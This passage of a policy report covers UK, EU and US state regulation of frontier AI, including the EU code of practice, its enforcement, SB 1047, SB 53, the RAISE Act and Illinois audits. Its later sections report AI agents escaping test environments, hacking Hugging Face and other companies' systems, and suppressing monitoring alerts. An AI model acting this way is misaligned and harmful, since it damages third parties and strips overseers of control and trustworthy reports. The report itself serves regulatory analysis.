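The same month, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill has little chance of passing without government support. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

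The strongest argument for a legal power to require access is what happened in September. If access depends on consent, a company or a foreign government can end it without breaking any British law, and might do so when a model is most dangerous. A statute could also protect the institute from ministers, who could otherwise close it or tell it to stop publishing. The public would probably approve. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

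Narayan has defended voluntary testing but said in August that ministers would consider legislation if it stopped protecting the public. Under the voluntary system, developers give the institute models without filters and work with it to fix problems, but a company that feared a penalty might hand over only what the law required. Britain also wants these companies to invest in the country.

A British law would be hard to enforce against the American developers. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was not available there. Such a law also could not override an order from the US government. It would have more effect on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and on any developer that did not want to lose British customers.

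In October the government moved somewhat closer to legislation. Narayan said on 12 October that it would "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans included no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on AI security incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation will set out the details.

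Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a more alarmed account of what appears to be the same amendment. She argues it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, Parliament should also decide who would oversee the testers. After the July incident, UK AISI published its mistakes and invited METR to review them, but no law required it to do either.

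## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union regulates frontier models by law, while Britain and the US federal government rely mainly on agreements that developers can leave. The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with advice from developers, researchers and campaigners. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine developers that break the Act. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not fined any developers.

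### A binding law and a voluntary code

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Developers of these models must test them, including by red-teaming, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

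These duties fill less than a page, so a developer may not know how much testing is enough. The code gives more detail in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to developers of all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models have systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

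Companies that sign the code can still face enforcement under the Act. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, though developers can rely on the code until those standards exist. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, therefore overstates the code's effect when it attributes a "presumption of conformity" to following it. The Commission calls the code "an adequate voluntary tool", a description that leaves room for it to disagree with a signatory about compliance.

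### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments. As under the Seoul commitments, each signatory writes a safety framework with its own risk limits, but the code also requires it to give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The developer then has to assess every model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with those limits. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safeguards, which include removing dangerous material from the training data and giving access only to vetted users at first.

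By the time of release, the developer must normally send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must then keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The first incident report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other serious harm.

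The duty to use outside evaluators is one of the most demanding in the code. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is much better at hacking than its last one, and its own staff have tested the filters and think they are good enough. The developer must also find qualified outside evaluators and give them enough access and time to test the model properly. If the evaluators get past the filters, they can't block the release, but the developer must weigh their finding when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must cover their work in its report to the AI Office. If it releases the model unchanged and criminals then use the same method, officials will have a written record that the developer knew about the weakness.

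A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can do this work.

### How the drafts changed

The Commission chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Those responsible for the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, they described themselves as AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included developers, smaller companies, universities and campaign groups.

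The participants first met on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants could send written comments on each. Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the Act's duties took effect.

Three provisions changed in ways that mattered to developers or civil society.

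The chairs at first planned to attach key performance indicators to the code's measures, so that officials could check how well companies carried them out. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Dropping the indicators gave companies more freedom and made their compliance harder to measure. The chairs also reduced the third draft's 16 commitments for models with systemic risk to ten.

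The first draft of the code asked for independent expert assessment only where appropriate. By the third draft, developers had to obtain it before release unless an exception applied. Google objected to compulsory outside testing in early 2025. Its objection had some basis in the Act, whose article on systemic risk requires tests but does not say that outsiders must run them. AI safety groups supported the requirement, and the chairs kept it in the final text, with the exceptions.

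The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil-society groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process over the treatment of risks to reliable information. The final version partly met the critics' objections. Discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

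The drafts show what changed but rarely why. The chairs received many comments and did not publish a record linking each change to the people who requested it.

### Privileged access or excessive burden

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access. Their main evidence was the separate workshops, where developers could question the chairs directly. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings with little room for discussion. The groups argued that this had weakened the code.

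The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began. It justified them by saying that developers would have to follow the code, and it promised to make minutes available to the other participants. This is a reasonable defence of consulting developers, who know best what a test costs and how long it takes, but it does less to justify the imbalance, because the chairs could have held equally detailed sessions with the critics.

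Access was unequal, but it is harder to show that this made the code worse for the public. The loss of the indicators and the weaker treatment of discrimination fit the groups' account. The chairs' decision to keep the duty to use outside evaluators does not, because some of the largest companies opposed that duty.

Businesses made the opposite complaint. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, saying the rules were unclear and too complicated. Google signed the code but warned that it might slow Europe's development and use of AI and that parts of it could expose trade secrets.

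The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, but the EU later postponed other parts of the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that this law mainly moved back the deadlines for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The costliest part of the code, the safety chapter, applies only to a small number of large developers, so a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would rarely have to follow it. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the pause, which suggests that it could manage the burden.

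### Who signed

The Commission listed 21 signatories to the full code in September 2026. The best-known American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best-known European ones were Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Eight of the sixteen original signatories to the Seoul commitments had signed the full code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

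OpenAI had taken part in the drafting. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it announced that it would sign if the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, approved the current version. This condition gave officials a reason not to reopen the text. There was no deadline for signing, but the Commission asked companies already offering models to sign before 1 August 2025.

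Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also thought the code would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that build on them.

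The history of the outside-evaluation duty gives the second reason some support. The first is a weaker reason not to sign, because a company outside the code has to work out for itself what the Act requires, though Meta may have preferred that freedom. The Commission has said that companies outside the code may get more requests for information, but Meta has avoided promising anything beyond what the law demands.

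xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that this part promoted AI safety, but that other parts harmed innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is some evidence against the idea that the safety chapter is too heavy for a frontier developer, since xAI accepted the chapter with the most work in it and rejected the two lighter ones.

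### OpenAI's safety documents before and after

OpenAI's updated safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covered three dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The update removed persuasion, which OpenAI had tested until then and on which recent models had reached its "medium" level of risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given further training). Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

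OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the code requires. OpenAI kept the older document as well, for practices that go beyond the law. The new framework differs in several ways:

- **Manipulation is back.** Harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, is one of four risk categories.
- **Reports have a review date.** OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. Further training that materially changes what a model can do may require an update sooner, which partly meets Adler's criticism.
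- **A European board has responsibility.** The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for the EU.
- **Changes leave a record.** OpenAI will publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI wrote the document for California's frontier AI law as well as the code, so not everything in it is a result of the code. Its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, comes from California. Publishing test results was not new, because OpenAI had already promised in April 2025 to describe the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model. The inclusion of manipulation is better evidence of the code's influence, because California's law does not list it as a catastrophic risk and OpenAI had dropped persuasion only three months before the final code appeared.

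The new framework is also least detailed on manipulation. It has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model in each tier can do, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to watch for misuse after release. That may be sensible, since laboratory tests are weak evidence of whether a model could swing an election. But without tiers, it is hard to see what result would make the company hold back a model because of manipulation.

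In its published summary, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. The code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies, so OpenAI promises less in the summary than it accepted when it signed. The full version that goes to the AI Office may be firmer. The two documents are good evidence that the code changed what OpenAI writes down and whom it makes responsible, but they do not show that OpenAI delayed or altered any model as a result.

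### The first months of enforcement

For a year after the duties took effect, the Commission could not penalise developers for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers start a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025).

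The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, less than half the number of technical specialists at UK AISI. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Bengio, who helped write the code, sits on the panel.

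The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and had not joined informal talks with the office, had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not name them. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had not asked every developer because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

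Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, but it is stronger than any power CAISI or UK AISI has. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer, and if the answers are inadequate, it can then evaluate the model.

Officials had more specific questions to ask after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which included the break-ins by Anthropic's models and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

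On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that officials wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the rules require, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about claims that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

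In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the answers to their questions.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Any case about these incidents would have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents, which began in internal tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

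A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. One argument for this reading is that an agent that attacks a working company's servers is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended. Another is that the Act tells developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The companies can respond that they never chose to test in real-world conditions, and a court may be reluctant to remove an exemption because of an accident. Bloomberg's sources mention another option, treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

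SaferAI had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet, of SaferAI, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In November, several organisations and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. This reliance is a serious weakness because developers choose which tests to run and describe their own results, and an office with 40 safety staff can re-examine only a few of them.

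*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar response. If a court then accepted the companies' reading of the exemption, the EU could not penalize developers for accidents in their pre-release tests.

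## How developers and legislators shaped US state laws

California and New York have laws that require frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. In both states the legislature first passed a stricter bill than the governor would accept. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote public letters about the first of these bills, California's SB 1047, so readers can compare their requests with what lawmakers gave them. California's current law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The state sued OpenAI over a hacking incident in November 2026, but reportedly under older, more general laws.

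### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set duties from the start of training. A developer first had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol.

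Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, or use it for anything beyond training and testing. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

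The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the fines could reach $20 million and then $60 million. These fines applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct before anyone was hurt.

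### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers made all its proposed changes. Its main objection was that the version before the committee let the state sue over the contents of a safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought the field was too new for officials to know what a good plan contained. The company had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product.

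Anthropic suggested that each company write its own plan. The state would mainly punish companies that failed to publish or carry out a plan, or that lied about it. If a catastrophe then happened partly because a plan was inadequate, the company would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model. It accepted that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, but argued that AI developers are different because they can train their products to refuse to help.

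Lawmakers amended the bill in August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The final text granted many of its requests:

| Anthropic's request | Final text of SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Restrict lawsuits before any harm | Mostly granted for fines; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
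| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Granted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Drop the yearly compliance role of outside regulators' guidance | Partly granted: the guidance was not binding, but audits were compulsory |

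The last row refers to Anthropic's complaint that developers would have to consider state guidance that did not yet exist. Lawmakers also refused to narrow the bill's whistleblower protections as much as Anthropic wanted.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could act before any harm had occurred, and that badly run audits could fail to focus on safety.

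### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also warned that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California.

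Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He slightly exaggerated, since OpenAI's letter objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board. But OpenAI did not argue that any of the bill's duties were impossible to meet. Its warning about departures from California was also weak, because the duties were not limited to companies based in the state.

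Google and Meta opposed the bill too. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, criticised it. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

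The veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument. He wrote that California did have a role in regulating the technology's national-security implications, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

### The working group's report

Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise on what should come next. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The writers came from universities and Carnegie, not from developers, and did not endorse or oppose any bill.

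The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know most about their models, it said, the state should make them disclose more, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. The report cites an index that scored major developers' openness in 2024. They averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduced risks, and 15% on their models' effects once in use.

Disclosure was only part of the package. The report also recommended:

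- **Outside evaluation.** Independent researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and have fewer commercial ties to it. But many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so the report supported legal protection for people who do it in good faith.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Many existing laws protect only employees who report illegal acts. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might be dangerous without being illegal, so the report suggested considering wider protection.
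- **Incident reporting.** Officials would collect reports of harm, as they do for aircraft and vaccines, and could spot dangers that no rule had anticipated.
- **Adjustable thresholds.** Officials should be able to revise the amount of computing power that brings a model under a law, or replace it with another measure.

The paper acknowledged the criticism that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without behaving better. It said a concrete plan for using the information would help prevent this.

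### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's opening section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), cites the working group's principles.

The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they use, how they protect the weights, and how they handle risks from models they use internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

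When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It normally sends state emergency officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If the developer releases such a model anyway, it breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt. But the developer could have chosen a weaker limit at the start, and it can change the limit later as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

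The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Only large developers face this penalty, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue has some duties but faces no fine for ignoring them. The public cannot sue over violations, although whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue.

SB 53 adopted the working group's recommendations unevenly. It protects employees who report a substantial danger even if no law has been broken, but only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. The Department of Technology must review the law's thresholds every year. Developers have to describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law neither requires them to hire any nor protects independent researchers. Earlier proposals included a compulsory shutdown capability and outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe. Illinois and California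 returned to audits in laws passed in 2026.

Newsom's main objection to the old law also applies to the new one. The new law uses the same computing threshold, so it still does not cover small but dangerous models, and it does not consider where a model is used. Newsom may have minded this less because a disclosure rule does less damage than a liability rule when it covers the wrong models.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law included several things Anthropic had failed to get in 2024, such as the 15-day deadline, no identity checks on cloud customers and narrower whistleblower provisions. It did not include Anthropic's proposal to link a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its safety plan.

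In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law lets developers substitute a federal standard for state rules only on incident reporting, and only if state officials decide that the standard is at least roughly as strict.

### New York's RAISE Act

Bommasani and colleagues mention early proposals in New York and Illinois for published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

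Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They gave up the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline that Anthropic had called too short in 2024. The law also gives the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, a new office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while continuing to ask for a federal law. Two large states now have similar rules, which partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

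| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in SB 53 |
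| Main duties | Take reasonable care; release no model with an unreasonable risk; yearly audit; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents in 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
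| Developers' positions | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought it probably worthwhile | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI lobbied against it, then asked for a stronger version | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

### Whether companies traded liability for disclosure

The table supports the view that companies accepted disclosure in exchange for avoiding liability. SB 1047's maximum fine for a newly trained model would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

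Anthropic itself had warned in its August 2024 letter that, with transparency alone, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability. SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure by requiring companies to follow whatever they publish, but they still decide how much to promise.

Under SB 53, the companies avoided new liability but kept the liability they already had. The law leaves duties under other laws intact, so someone injured by an AI system can still sue its developer for negligence. The companies also did not act as a group, since Anthropic had proposed sharing liability for catastrophes when it asked for fewer rules.

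Defenders of SB 53 can argue that disclosure was the most that could become law, and the record supports them. The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills, but these also needed the governors' approval. California's Assembly needed 54 votes to override a veto, five more than SB 1047 had received, so supporters of a stricter law had to satisfy Newsom. In New York, Hochul also required weaker terms in exchange for her signature. The evidence does not show how much the companies' lobbying influenced either governor, or whether Newsom would have signed a version of SB 53 with audits or larger fines.

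### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has led developers to write new documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with it. Both companies kept their older safety policies as voluntary documents. This could weaken the law, because a company can put its modest promises in the compliance document and its ambitious ones in the voluntary one. The attorney general may then find it harder to punish a breach of the ambitious promises, although false statements about managing catastrophic risk are still illegal.

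In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

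According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said that its safety report on the model had clarified it. The allegation remains unproven. Because of SB 53, the dispute concerns a possible violation of law and not only of a voluntary promise. The law also exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would help a developer whose framework is ambiguous.

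California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 as of early December 2026. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He will need such staff to judge whether a developer has followed a technical framework.

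The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The closest other category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the attack fits that category.

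In August OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger controls to stop models bypassing a developer's internal security.

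Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quotes an expert's view that stricter rules might also hold back its competitors. OpenAI has an interest in making rivals pay for controls that it now has to build anyway. But the proposal would still address the kind of failure that had just happened, so the company's motives are a poor reason to reject it.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by early October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the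 claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both remedies would go well beyond SB 53's fine of $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

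Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. Bonta cites its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing safety information can therefore help a state hold a developer liable under older laws, which gives developers a reason to publish no more than the law requires.

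## Outside auditors and evaluators inside companies

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California will register auditors but will not require developers to hire them. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see much more than most earlier testers could, but the companies choose them and limit what they can see and publish.

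### What an audit examines

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to withhold any model that would give a novice substantial help. An outsider could check on this in several ways:

| Type of check | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Can this model help a novice make a weapon? | The model, preferably without safeguards, and enough time and computing power |
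| Compliance audit | Did the company run the promised test before release and act on the result? | Dated internal records, the full framework and the staff who made the decision |
| Adequacy review | Would the test catch a dangerous model, and is the limit strict enough? | The company's reasoning, unpublished results, internal criticism and staff interviews |

A company can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, a compliance auditor can truthfully report that a company ran the test it promised, even if that test is too easy to reveal a dangerous model. An adequacy review would find this flaw, but it is the hardest check to do well because there is no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable.

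CAISI, UK AISI and the outside evaluators required by the EU code mainly test models. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord will do work closer to a compliance audit.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law applies mainly to the same large developers as California's SB 53.

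The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company that grows large enough later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

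The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence for an unwelcome finding.

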